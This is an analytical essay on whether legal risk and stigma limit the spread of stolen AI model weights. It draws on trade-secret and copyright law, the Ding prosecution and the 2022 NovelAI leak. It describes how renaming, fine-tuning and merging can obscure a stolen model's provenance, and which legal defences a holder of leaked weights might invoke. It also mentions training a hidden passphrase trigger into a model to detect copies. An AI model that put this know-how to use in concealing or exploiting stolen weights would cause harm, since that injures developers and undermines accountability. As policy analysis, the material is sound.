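# Legal exposure and stigma as limits on how far stolen AI models spread

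## Stolen weights, open release and what it means for a model to spread

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training, which determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone with the weights and suitable code and hardware can run the model. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Others keep them on guarded servers and sell access through a website or a programming interface. If a thief or a careless partner passes on a closed model's weights, people can copy and share them as easily as any other large file. But a company, university or hosting platform that openly uses them risks legal trouble and damage to its reputation.

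How much does that risk limit the spread of a stolen model, compared with one that its developer gives away? People who expect both to spread alike will regard a theft as an involuntary release, while those who expect the law to confine the stolen copy will fear the theft less, or at least fear different people. The evidence comes from a handful of leaked AI models and from older cases of leaked source code, pirated software, music and books, and industrial secrets that firms in one country took from firms in another.

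### Weights and derivatives

RAND, an American research institute, describes weights as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. VentureBeat reported in 2023 that, according to RAND's researchers, a thief could use the full model for a tiny fraction of what it cost to train, because the weights are already the product of the computing power, data and algorithmic work. Jason Clinton, the chief information security officer of the AI company Anthropic, told VentureBeat that he spent almost half his time thinking about how to protect the one file that holds the weights.

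A user cannot run a model with its weights alone. The user also needs code that reproduces the model's architecture (the order of its layers and the mathematical operations in each) and accelerators, the specialised chips with fast memory that do the arithmetic.

People usually modify the models they obtain. Fine-tuning is further training on new data, such as text in a language the developer neglected. A merge combines the weights of two or more models, usually without further training. Quantization stores each weight at lower precision, say four bits instead of sixteen, so the model needs less memory but often loses some quality. Each method yields a derivative, a new model made from someone else's weights. The NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency that reported on open weights in 2024, noted that such work typically takes far less knowledge, money and computing power than training from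 scratch. It also noted that people can use fine-tuning to remove a model's safeguards and then pass on the altered copy. A derivative's weights differ from its parent's, so a simple check for identical files no longer reveals its provenance, meaning where the weights came from and through which earlier models.

### Release, secret theft and published theft

In an open-weight release, a developer publishes its model's weights under a licence that allows others to download and use them. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its largest model this way in July 2026. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, describes a design with 2.8 trillion weights, 93 layers and 896 sub-networks, or "experts", of which 16 handle any one piece of text. It even names the function that links one step of the calculation to the next. Two large hardware companies are publicly associated with the model, as Dell carries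 the card on its own model hub and NVIDIA has a page for the model.

Theft here includes both intrusions from outside and leaks by people with authorised access, since the developer consents to neither. Spread depends more on what the thief does next. An intelligence service that copies a model and runs it only in its own data centre may do great harm, but outsiders cannot adopt the model, so the case provides no evidence of whether companies would have shunned it. If the thief posts the file instead, anyone can take it, as with an open release, and the main difference is that the developer did not give permission. Only published thefts therefore directly test how illegality affects adoption, and even that test is slightly confounded because leaked files usually come without documentation, updates or support.

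### Circulation, private use and open adoption

A model can spread in three senses, and they leave very different traces.

Circulation means that copies of the file pass from person to person by any channel. Researchers can observe some of it, including the number of computers sharing a torrent, mirror sites, and uploads that reappear after a platform removes them. They can tell little from the channel about whether the sharing is legal. For example, the French company Mistral AI lawfully released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that, as the NTIA points out, keeps any single party from controlling distribution.

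Private use, which means running or modifying the model without telling outsiders, leaves almost no public data. Outsiders learn of it when an employee talks, a lawsuit forces disclosure, or people answer a survey honestly. Private use of lawful models is also hard to detect. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, found that American firms widely use Chinese open-weight models but that much of this use is hard to track.

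Open adoption means hosting, building, publishing or selling publicly under one's own name. There is plenty of data on it, such as download counts, derivatives that list their parent model, papers, support in standard software and product announcements. The joint House report gives examples. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, names Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which owns the coding tool Cursor, as companies that deploy Chinese open-weight models. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, Anysphere built its flagship proprietary model on a Moonshot base. All three companies briefed the lawmakers on their use of these models, which a firm that had built on stolen weights could hardly have done without confessing.

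A stolen model may have few public derivatives because people left it alone or because they used it without saying so. Because the data are uneven, counts of open adoption cannot distinguish between the two.

### Why a stolen model should spread less

An open model grows more useful after its release because outsiders work on it in public. Platforms host the file. Engineers adapt standard software to run it quickly, and others quantize it for cheaper machines or fine-tune it for medicine or law. Researchers test it and publish their findings. Companies build products on it and pay people to maintain them. Each contribution makes the model easier or cheaper for the next person to use. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) opposes open release at the frontier but lists customisation, reproducible research and independent auditing among the benefits of open weights.

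A stolen model needs the same help, and everyone who gives it in public leaves evidence against themselves. The owner can identify the host and demand removal. The engineer's code carries a name and a date, the researcher's paper has to identify the model, and the company has customers, investors and assets that a court can reach. Those best able to improve the model therefore tend to have the most to lose. If this argument is right, illegality should barely reduce circulation, discourage some private use, and suppress most open adoption. Private users should also be left with a cruder model than an equivalent open release would have become, because few people would publish improvements.

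A comment to the NTIA from the code-hosting company GitHub supports part of this. GitHub wrote that "the default state is obscurity" even for material anyone can reach on the internet, and that wide availability depends on discovery, which platforms govern. Lawful models also have public supporters. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes a July 2026 letter in which more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights. The same companies probably would not sign a letter defending a stolen model.

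No published paper appears to set out the whole argument. The closest, *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), models how long different actors wait for an adequate substitute when a developer withholds a model. Each actor *i* has several independent routes to a substitute, such as theft, leakage, independent development or a competitor's release. Route *j* succeeds at a constant yearly rate λ<sub>ij</sub>, the rates add up to λ<sub>i</sub>, and the average wait is 1/λ<sub>i</sub>. Commey assumes, for illustration, total rates of 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. A state agency or an organised criminal group may be able to steal weights, while a small defender often has no such route.

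In these terms, the argument from illegality is that after a thief publishes the weights, λ rises sharply for people willing to break the law but hardly changes for everyone else. Commey does not model that case, but he lists the time and cost for defenders to obtain and "legally use" a substitute among six quantities that nobody has measured.

### Objections

Serious misuse needs few users. A criminal group planning an attack doesn't need a hosting platform's approval or a published paper, and a copyright suit would hardly deter it. In Commey's model, opportunistic attackers with almost no other route to a capability gain nearly all of it from public availability, whereas sophisticated actors might have got it anyway. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) partly answers this concern by pointing out that the largest models take so much computing power and skill to serve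 and fine-tune that the risk comes mainly from well-resourced actors. It also warns that a single modification can give many users a model without working safeguards. But someone has to host or distribute the modified copy to reach those users, and legal exposure matters again at that point.

Publication is also irreversible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that no one can roll back all existing copies of published weights, and that motivated actors can still find a model that someone has rehosted or stored locally. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) likewise treats the moment when weights become public as the critical boundary. All this applies equally to stolen weights. Motivated people will still be able to find them, but that does not mean a hospital or a software firm will build on them.

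A harder objection is that derivatives can hide their origin. A company could fine-tune a stolen model, rename it and sell access over the internet, and its customers would see only the outputs. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, suggests that a developer could detect such copies by training its model to respond in a peculiar way to a secret passphrase, then typing the passphrase into a suspect service. Fine-tuning or merging might weaken such a trigger. Still, to conceal the model's origin, the seller has to keep its engineers, investors and any future buyer either ignorant or silent.

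Muffett makes the most sweeping objection in *“Securing Model Weights” considered pointless*, arguing that attempts to control weights will fail, as did attempts to control the Unix source code, cryptography, and copied music and films. Universities received the source code for Unix, an operating system owned by AT&T, under severe legal restrictions. Muffett recalls that people largely ignored these restrictions, and that enthusiasts copied and hoarded the code. This went on from about 1975 to about 1995, when Linux, a free alternative, became a credible replacement and took over most of the field.

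His history is good evidence that legal restrictions do not stop copied code from circulating among insiders, but weaker evidence about open adoption. By his account, the copied code stayed for two decades with people who hoarded it, and the system that finally spread everywhere was a lawful substitute.

### Limits that have nothing to do with the law

A stolen model may also fail to spread because few people can run it, or because few want it. A model with one trillion weights at one byte each is a file of about 1 TB, which takes roughly 22 hours to download over a 100 Mbit/s home connection. To run it at speed, the user needs a server with more than 1 TB of accelerator memory. The weights alone need at least thirteen 80 GB cards, and each conversation takes up more memory. Quantizing the weights to four bits cuts the download to about 11 hours and the minimum to seven cards.

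Kimi K3 at full size is also much easier to download than to run. At four bits per weight, its 2.8 trillion weights fill at least 1.4 TB, which would take about 31 hours to download on the same connection, but Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators to serve it. Commey remarks that "downloadable" and "usable" remain far apart for anyone without such equipment. People willing to wait longer for output can use less hardware. Muffett mentions people running models of 671 billion weights on $1,500 PCs for amusement. That may be enough for a hobbyist or a patient criminal, but hardly for a business with thousands of customers.

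Legal limits on a model's spread depend partly on the hardware it needs. The NTIA observes that large or heavily used models are more likely to depend on commercial data centres, and that size and use therefore affect how well takedown requests work. If a thief rents 64 accelerators, a request can go to the company that provides them, but there is no such company when someone runs a small model on their own laptop.

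Missing code could be another obstacle. In a forum discussion, *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, one participant guessed that reconstructing a frontier model from only a list of named tables of weights might take from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how novel the design was. Several participants thought this scenario unrealistic, because a thief who can reach the weights can very likely take much of the code too.

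Stolen models also compete with legal ones. Commey cites a July 2026 finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight systems perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed systems released four to seven months earlier. In the institute's 2025 tests, the lag was six to ten months. If the lag is similar for other work, a company that takes the legal risk of using a stolen model gains perhaps half a year.

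In a post he calls hastily written, Banerjee draws similar conclusions about the thief. He argues that a state such as Russia could not undercut OpenAI's prices, because it lacks the chips and the economies of scale. If OpenAI had not yet released the stolen model, it could do so and win the customers back. Other governments might pay $100 million or more for a copy, but they would be less willing if open models were only a few months behind. Publishing the weights would reveal the theft and harm a state's diplomatic relations, so he thinks ideological hackers are more likely to do it than states. Most of these reasons are commercial or diplomatic, and they would apply even if no court ever heard a case. If nobody adopts a stolen model, that is therefore weak evidence that the law deterred people, unless the model was clearly better than the legal alternatives and ran on hardware users already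 had.

### The record to December 2026

No public account up to December 2026 describes an intruder stealing a leading closed model from a frontier developer and publishing its weights. The nearest cases, all smaller or less direct, are the theft from the image-generation company NovelAI in 2022, the leak of Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and the leak of a Mistral model under the name Miqu in 2024. In *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters story from the autumn of 2026, Alper reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have described many cases of Chinese firms training models on their systems' outputs, but that few thefts of weights are known. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House's China committee, had just asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on every known attempt.

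His request points to the weakness of this record. A developer may not notice a secret theft, or may notice and say nothing, so the lack of reports is weak evidence about what intelligence services hold. It is stronger evidence about published thefts, because a frontier model on a public file-sharing network would attract thousands of curious users, and its developer could compare the file with its own weights.

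## What the law makes risky for someone who holds stolen weights

A developer that finds its own weights in a public file has two main legal tools, trade-secret law and copyright. Trade-secret law gives the developer a claim against people who acquire, use or pass on the file, but the protection weakens as the file spreads. Copyright would give it a quick way to get hosts to remove copies, but may not cover weights, because copyright requires a human author and a training program computes the weights.

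### Trade secrets in American law

Civil claims usually rest on the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, in Title 18 of the U.S. Code. Under the Act, almost any technical or business information, including programs and codes, can be a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The information must also have economic value because people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily obtain it by proper means. Weights on a guarded server appear to meet both conditions. A rival cannot read the weights off the product, and even a team that trained the same design on the same data would normally end up with different weights.

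Someone who didn't steal a trade secret can still be liable for misappropriating it. Misappropriation includes acquiring, using or disclosing a secret when one "knows or has reason to know" that it came through improper means, such as theft, bribery or a breach of confidence. The owner therefore has a claim against a person who downloads a file labelled as a leaked model, even if they never run it. The owner probably has no claim against a company that buys a renamed derivative from a plausible seller, at least until the owner writes to the company or the seller's account stops being believable.

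A court can order the user to stop. It can also award the owner's actual loss plus any unjust gain not already counted in that loss, or set a reasonable royalty instead. If the misappropriation was wilful and malicious, the court can award up to twice that sum in addition, plus the owner's legal fees. A start-up whose use cost the developer $20 million could owe $60 million before fees. The owner has three years to sue from when it discovered the misappropriation, or should have with reasonable diligence, so a company that hides its use well cannot simply wait for the claim to expire.

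The owner still has to prove that it had a secret. Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Reverses $40 Million Trade Secret Verdict* describes a dispute between two makers of chip-manufacturing equipment, Comet and XP Power. Three senior engineers left Comet for XP and allegedly took thousands of confidential documents. In July 2026 a federal appeals court threw out Comet's $40 million award because the trial judge had told the jury that XP must prove the information was readily ascertainable. Under the federal Act, the plaintiff must prove that the information was not readily ascertainable, and evidence of theft alone is not enough. A developer could easily prove this about its weights on the day of a leak, but it might struggle a year later, once thousands of people have the file.

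The criminal offence is narrower. Section 1832 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime to receive, buy or possess a trade secret knowing that it was stolen, so having reason to know is not enough. Prosecutors must also show that the holder intended the secret to benefit someone other than its owner economically. The holder must know that this will injure the owner, as the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024) explains. A hobbyist who runs a leaked model out of curiosity has probably not committed the offence, but an engineer who knowingly builds a paid product on one probably has.

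An individual convicted of trade secret theft faces up to ten years in prison. For an organisation, the maximum fine is $5 million or three times the secret's value to it, whichever is greater. That value includes the research costs it avoided, so a court could fine a company up to $300 million if developing a comparable model would have cost it $100 million. A separate offence, economic espionage, applies when the holder intends or knows that a foreign government will benefit. The maximum penalty is then 15 years in prison for an individual and, for an organisation, a fine of $10 million or three times the secret's value, whichever is greater.

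Both the civil and the criminal rules apply to conduct abroad if the offender is an American citizen, permanent resident or organisation, or if someone took a step in the United States that furthered the offence. Even then, a judgment may be hard to collect from a company with no American assets.

### The European rule on goods

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016) sets a similar standard for EU member states. A trade secret is information that people in the relevant circles do not generally know and cannot readily access. A recipient acts unlawfully if they knew, or in the circumstances ought to have known, that the secret came directly or indirectly from someone who was using or disclosing it unlawfully.

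The directive also covers products. According to the text that EU Monitor reproduces, people use a secret unlawfully when they make, offer, import, export or store "infringing goods", if they knew or ought to have known of the unlawful use behind them. IPPT's *Trade Secrets* defines these as goods whose design, functioning, production or marketing "significantly benefits" from an unlawfully acquired, used or disclosed secret. An importer of a translation device that runs on a stolen model could be liable without ever having held the weights as a separate file. Courts can award damages, ban further use and order a recall. The limitation period can be at most six years, according to legalblog.ie's *EU & Trade Secrets*.

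Whether this rule covers a derived model will depend on the facts. A lightly fine-tuned copy of a stolen model gets nearly all its ability from the original and would almost certainly be covered. If someone merges five models and only one was stolen, experts would have to argue over how much the result benefits from the stolen one. The rule also may not cover access sold over the internet, because it applies to "goods" and such access is a service. This would hardly help the seller, since running the model is itself a use of the secret, but it might help the seller's customers, who never touch the weights.

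### Secrets that anyone can download

The obvious defence for a late recipient is that the weights are no longer secret. This defence can work well, as a dispute over DVDs shows.

Film studios scrambled DVDs with a system called CSS, and the DVD Copy Control Association licensed the keys to manufacturers under strict confidentiality. In October 1999 a program called DeCSS that undid the scrambling appeared online. Its alleged author, a Norwegian named Jon Johansen, had apparently worked out the method from a licensed company's software, in breach of its licence. The film industry's lawyers sent 66 letters to websites and internet providers that November, and about 25 of the sites came down. By the time the association sued, 82 days after the first posting, at least 118 web pages in 11 American states and 11 countries hosted DeCSS or linked to it. The suit prompted programmers to spread the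 code further by handing out diskettes at the courthouse and printing parts of it on T-shirts.

A California judge ordered the defendants to stop posting the program. He reasoned that if internet publication ended a secret's protection, thieves would have a strong reason to post what they stole as quickly and widely as possible. One defendant, Andrew Bunner, appealed. In *DVD Copy Control v. Bunner* (2003), the Supreme Court of California held that the order did not violate his right to free speech. But the court assumed without deciding that the secret had survived publication, and left that question to a lower court.

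In *DVD Copy Control Association Inc. v. Andrew Bunner* (2004), the California Court of Appeal ruled for Bunner. It accepted that a trade secret can survive an obscure, brief or otherwise limited posting, so long as competitors and others who could profit from it have not generally learned of it, but said that widespread anonymous publication may destroy it. If the information was already public knowledge when Bunner posted it, he could not be liable for posting it again, because he would not have been disclosing a secret. The association argued that anyone who knew of the improper origin should remain liable however widely the code had spread, but it lost, having no evidence of when Bunner first posted the program.

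The legal risk of holding stolen weights could therefore depend heavily on when they were downloaded. The leaker disclosed a secret and remains liable for doing so. A company that downloaded the file within hours of the leak is in nearly as bad a position, but one that downloads it a year later, when dozens of sites host copies, can argue that it acquired nothing secret.

Building a business on that argument would be reckless. *Bunner* applied California law to an order against publishing a small program, and a federal judge in a case about commercial use of a model would not have to follow it. A terabyte file is also harder to spread than a small program, so a developer that acts within hours has a better chance of keeping the leak limited.

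Whether the secret has kept its value could be a harder issue for both sides. The California court asked whether the information was still valuable to its creator despite publication. A scrambling system loses much of its purpose once anyone can undo it, but a leaked model may go on earning money because most customers still want a lawful, supported service. Its developer could cite that revenue as proof that the secret has kept its value. The defendant would answer that the revenue comes from reputation, servers and support rather than secrecy. The defendant's argument seems to fit the definition of a trade secret better, since the value has to come from others not knowing the information.

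Even if material is no longer a trade secret, distributing it can still be illegal for other reasons. The Los Angeles Times (2004), reporting Bunner's victory, noted that a federal appeals court had upheld a ban on publishing DeCSS in a separate case in 2001. That case rested on copyright law's prohibition on tools that defeat copy protection, which applies whether or not the tool is secret.

### Copyright and the takedown notice

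Copyright would be a developer's natural fallback because it survives publication, but it is unsettled whether weights qualify. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court in Washington held that an American copyright requires a human author. The case concerned a picture that its owner credited entirely to a machine, so it does not decide the question for weights. The requirement is still a difficulty for developers, because engineers write the training program, but the program then adjusts billions of numbers that no person chose or could have predicted.

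Developers can reply that people select the data, design the architecture, set the training goals and correct the result over many rounds, much as a photographer chooses the scene and lens without controlling every detail of the image. Their opponents can say that these choices amount to designing a process, and American copyright does not protect processes or methods of operation. A copyright claim over any human-written code and documentation in a leaked package is much safer, but someone who wants only the weights can delete or replace those files.

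The uncertainty matters because the fastest way to remove a file from the American internet depends on copyright. Section 512 of the copyright statute, part of the DMCA, protects a host from damages for what its users upload. In return, the host must name an agent to receive complaints, have a policy for cutting off repeat infringers, act quickly once it learns of infringing material, and not profit directly from infringement it has the power to control. A copyright owner starts the process with a takedown notice that identifies the work and the copy. In the notice, the owner states a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised, and the sender declares under penalty of perjury that they act for the owner.

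The uploader can send a counter-notice, swearing to a good-faith belief that the host removed the file by mistake. The counter-notice must include the uploader's name and address, and their consent to a federal court's jurisdiction. The host then restores the file after 10 to 14 business days unless the complainant has sued.

A developer can use this takedown procedure almost as effectively with a doubtful copyright as with a valid one. The host keeps its legal protection by complying and gains nothing by disputing authorship. An anonymous uploader can object only by revealing their identity to the developer, who could then sue them. A sender is liable for knowingly misrepresenting that material infringes, but a sincere position on an unsettled legal question is unlikely to count as knowing misrepresentation. Meta sent takedown notices over LLaMA in 2023, as Anthropic did over its leaked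 Claude Code source in 2026.

Copyright takedown notices are weakest against an uploader who is willing to give their name. The developer would then have to sue or give up on removing that copy, and a court could rule that copyright doesn't protect weights. That ruling would hurt every developer that relies on notices, so some might prefer to leave one mirror up.

Trade-secret law has no equivalent of section 512's notice procedure. A developer can still write to a host, and the letter gives the host reason to know that the file is stolen, which the trade-secret statute requires for liability. But section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields hosts from many civil claims over users' posts. Section 230 makes an exception for intellectual-property law, but Congress provided in the 2016 Act that other statutes should not treat that Act as an intellectual-property law. A host can therefore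 argue that section 230 protects it from a civil suit under the Act, though not from a federal prosecution. The EU's Digital Services Act has a broader notice procedure, which lets people notify a host of any illegal content, not only copyright infringement.

A host's own rules can make many of these legal questions irrelevant in practice. Hugging Face, the best-known public library of AI models, forbids uploads that violate other people's rights, so it can remove a stolen model without deciding whether the weights have copyright. It also has a commercial reason to do so, because Nvidia, which has agreed to buy the platform, sells chips to the companies whose models a thief would most want to take.

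### One leaked file in four hands

Suppose a contractor posts a closed model's weights as a torrent, under the model's real name, and the press reports it the same day.

Someone who anonymously downloads stolen weights has acquired a trade secret with reason to know that it was stolen. Because BitTorrent programs normally upload pieces of a file while they download it, the person has probably disclosed the secret as well. The developer can join the torrent, record the other participants' internet addresses and ask a court to make their providers name the subscribers. This would rarely be worthwhile, because a suit would usually cost more than the person could pay and a company gains little from suing hobbyists one at a time. After the download ends, nobody else can see the person run the model. The worst outcome is probably a warning letter, although someone who works in AI might also risk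 their job.

If a hosting platform carries a copy, anyone can find it with a search, including the developer, who will probably send a takedown notice within hours. If the platform ignored the notice, it would lose its protection from copyright damages. It could also face a trade-secret claim, and a section 230 defense against that claim might fail. It would also anger companies that publish lawful models there and pay for its services. Hosting one more file brings the platform almost nothing, so it will nearly always remove the model, whether or not it thinks the developer would win in court.

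A start-up that sells access to the model stands to lose the most. The developer can claim its own lost sales or the start-up's profits, ask for triple that amount for wilful use, and seek an order that shuts down the product. The founders could face prosecution, since they knowingly used a stolen secret for profit. They may be discovered if a rival recognises the model's outputs or an investor asks for training records that do not exist. If the founders obtained the file after it had spread widely, they can cite *Bunner* in their defence. But they would have to pay for years of litigation, and if they won, any competitor could download and sell the same model.

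A university laboratory that studies the model causes little financial loss. Prosecutors would struggle to show that it meant to use the secret for anyone's economic benefit, and a court would have few profits to award. A public university has an extra defence, because the trade-secret chapter does not cover otherwise lawful activity by a state's governmental bodies. The work would still be hard to publish, because the paper would reveal the use and the university's lawyers would see that the developer could sue over the acquisition even if nobody made money. The researchers could also lose a funder, a conference's approval or their access to the developer's other models. A private, unpublished test carries much less risk.

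### What a customer's lawyers check

A larger company will usually encounter a stolen model through a supplier rather than a torrent. *Unlocking the Weights*, a 2026 guide from the American law firm Cooley, lists what businesses should check before they deploy an open-weight model. Cooley wrote it for lawful models, but a stolen one would have trouble passing many of the checks.

Cooley says lawyers should first confirm that the licence permits the planned use, including fine-tuning, redistribution and sale to customers. A stolen model has no valid licence, and a thief cannot grant one. Cooley also tells companies to trace the origin and licensing history of weights as far as possible, especially if the weights have been modified or came through an intermediary. A renamed derivative could pass a superficial check, but it would need false records to pass a careful one, which would add fraud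 to the supplier's legal exposure.

The firm also warns that companies running models themselves may have no indemnity, which is a supplier's promise to cover their legal losses. A customer might demand one from the start-up in the example, but the start-up could pay only what it had, and the lawsuit that triggered the indemnity might bankrupt the start-up. The list also includes the developer's ownership, any trade restrictions, and a plan for losing access to the model.

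These checks make it harder for a company to claim innocence later, because under the "reason to know" standard a court can ask what an ordinary review would have revealed. They do not protect a company that wants to cheat, and a small firm with no lawyers may never do them.

### Export controls and duties on developers

Governments could also restrict the movement of weights directly. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The rule exempted published weights. In May 2025, shortly before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Under such a rule, the government would not have to prove an economic motive to bring a case against someone who sent stolen weights abroad.

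Cooley reports that lawmakers have begun to examine the movement of advanced models and weights across borders. It advises companies to watch for restrictions on particular countries and providers, and to check whether a model or its developer is subject to export controls or appears on an entity list, the government's register of restricted foreign organisations.

Some recent AI laws address theft by placing duties on developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required adequate cybersecurity for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. Neither duty applies to someone who downloads a leaked file, but both could affect a case against them. A developer that documents and follows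 strong security has better evidence that it took reasonable measures to keep the weights secret, but if it ignored its own published rules, the defendant can argue that it did not.

### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

The best-known American criminal case over AI secrets concerns technical files that an employee took from Google, not model weights. Linwei Ding joined the company as a software engineer in 2019. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, prosecutors alleged that he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023. The files described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. During this period he was discussing a senior post at a young Chinese technology company, and he later founded his own, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology.

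In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions in August because there was too little evidence that Ding intended or knew his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. The judge upheld the theft counts, although Ding's lawyers had argued at trial that the documents were not trade secrets.

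Each remaining count carried up to ten years. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day short of 12 months, with two years of supervised release and more than $189,000 in restitution. NDTV Profit reports that the sentence exceeded the standard range of zero to six months, and that the judge thought this range did not fully reflect the seriousness of the theft. The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts, and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing his conviction.

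The jury considered only Ding's case, so the verdict is of little use in predicting how a court would treat a company that merely used stolen files. It does suggest that the maximum penalties don't reliably predict the sentence a defendant will receive, and that the foreign-government link is hard to prove even against someone who pursued business in China while taking the files.

The US government has sanctioned other parties, which requires no trial. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of January 2023 allows it to penalise foreigners who knowingly engage in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets. King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) describes the act's first use, in February 2026, against a Russian broker and two companies that had dealt in secrets stolen from an American firm.

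On 19 October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and four other Chinese companies, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). One of the four was MiraclePlus, a start-up incubator that the department accused of giving Zhisuan seed money in exchange for a stake. The other three had links to MiraclePlus. China's commerce ministry objected and promised unspecified "necessary measures".

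The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reports that the sanctions may include frozen American assets and banking restrictions. The firm, MiraclePlus, denied ever investing in Zhisuan, said the sanctions came without warning, and is trying to have them lifted.

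## The NovelAI theft of October 2022

NovelAI is a subscription service run by Anlatan, a company formed in June 2021. It began as a story-writing tool and added an anime-style image generator on 3 October 2022. Its engineers had built the generator by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion, an image model that Stability AI had released openly that August, on a large set of anime images. Subscribers paid $10 a month for about 200 images or $25 a month for unlimited images.

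On 6 October, hackers broke into NovelAI's server and published the model and its training code as a torrent (Zhang, Yuan and Xiong, 2023, *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium*). Analytics India Magazine's *When Stability AI Went Rogue On Reddit Rampage* attributes the theft to a user of the anonymous message board 4chan who exploited a weakness on GitHub.

The theft is a fairly good test of whether illegality limits adoption, because neither hardware nor quality kept people from using the stolen model. One copy of the weights is a 4.27 GB file, which takes about six minutes to download at 100 Mbit/s. On 10 October, *新闻* ("News"), novelai.dev's Chinese-language chronicle of the image-generation hobby, noted that the usual software for running such models now worked on graphics cards with only 4 GB of memory. The model also drew anime better than the free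 Stable Diffusion model it was based on, which is why people had been paying for it.

### The ban on AUTOMATIC1111

Many hobbyists ran Stable Diffusion through a free web interface built by a developer known as AUTOMATIC1111. Shortly after the leak, he added support for hypernetworks, small extra networks that steer a model towards a particular style. NovelAI used them, so his interface could now run the leaked package in full. NovelAI's team accused him of copying its stolen code.

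He denied it. According to novelai.dev, he said that his code drew on older, openly published research, that the disputed function had been public since 21 December 2021, and that NovelAI had used his code. A moderator of the Stable Diffusion community asked him to remove the hypernetwork feature. He refused because he had written the code himself and NovelAI had not invented hypernetworks. Stability AI then banned him from its Discord server.

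Stability AI's chief executive, Emad Mostaque, defended the ban in a question session transcribed in imaginAIry's *Q&A with Emad Mostaque*. He praised the interface but said the company had "a very strict no-support policy for stolen code" and could not support leaked models either, citing safety and "very dangerous liability concerns". He accepted part of the developer's counterclaim, saying that NovelAI had copied some code released under the AGPL, an open-source licence that requires users to share their changes, but had withdrawn it when notified and apologised. He also said he had relied partly on private messages, so outsiders cannot fully check his decision.

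Stability AI also took control of the main Stable Diffusion forum on Reddit and removed most of its moderators. On 13 October the link to AUTOMATIC1111's interface disappeared from the forum's pinned guide. Users objected so strongly that David Ha, the company's new head of strategy, promised to give up control of the forum and restore the moderators' powers. Analytics India Magazine called the allegations against AUTOMATIC1111 unfounded.

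The ban did not visibly harm his interface. *Prompt Pirates Need a Map* (2025), a paper on recovering the text behind generated images, reports that it had 153,000 stars on GitHub, where users star projects they like or want to find again. Diffusers, Hugging Face's widely used library for the same kind of model, had 30,700. Nobody knows how many stars the interface would have had without the ban. The ban covered only one chat server, and Mostaque stressed that Stability AI had not tried to take the code off GitHub. Since the interface ran lawful models equally well, people could recommend it without endorsing the theft.

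### Takedown notices and surviving copies

On 19 October novelai.dev reported that download links to the models were failing and asked readers to help with mirrors. A few days later a user thought that the Chinese internet company Baidu was blocking the file.

On 30 November Anlatan (2022) sent GitHub a takedown notice against one repository and 23 copies made by other users. Anlatan said that the repository linked to the leaked software and contained part of the company's server code, and that this was the second time it had caught the same user. The user seems to have renamed the repository between the two incidents, since it was now called "ImageAI" while 16 of the copies still had "NovelAI" in their names. The notice named a directory of ordinary code, so Anlatan did not have to rely on a copyright in the weights alone.

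Hugging Face hosted copies of the model that were openly labelled as leaked. deepghs' *animefull-latest* describes the weights as "the officially leaked models from NovelAI", and a companion repository, *animefull latest ckpt*, recommends them for "general model training". SurpassHR uploaded a file to *ModelBackup* with the comment "NovelAI Leak", and it was still online about two years later. A host that removes files only after complaints will keep whatever the owner fails to report, even files labelled as stolen. The companion repository had only 12 downloads in a month in early 2025, but by then anyone who wanted the model had probably had it for years or was using something built from it.

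### How a merge carries stolen weights

Hobbyists soon combined NovelAI's model with others. This was easy because most anime models of the time were also based on Stable Diffusion, so their weights matched one for one and a program could average them.

Suppose that one particular weight is 0.50 in Stable Diffusion, 0.80 in NovelAI's model and 0.40 in a lawful fine-tune. An equal merge of NovelAI's model and the lawful one gives

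0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.60.

The new value matches neither parent model's, and the maker can give the merge any name. But NovelAI's training had raised this weight by 0.30, and the merge keeps half of that increase. The merged value is the original 0.50, plus 0.15 from NovelAI and minus 0.05 from the lawful model.

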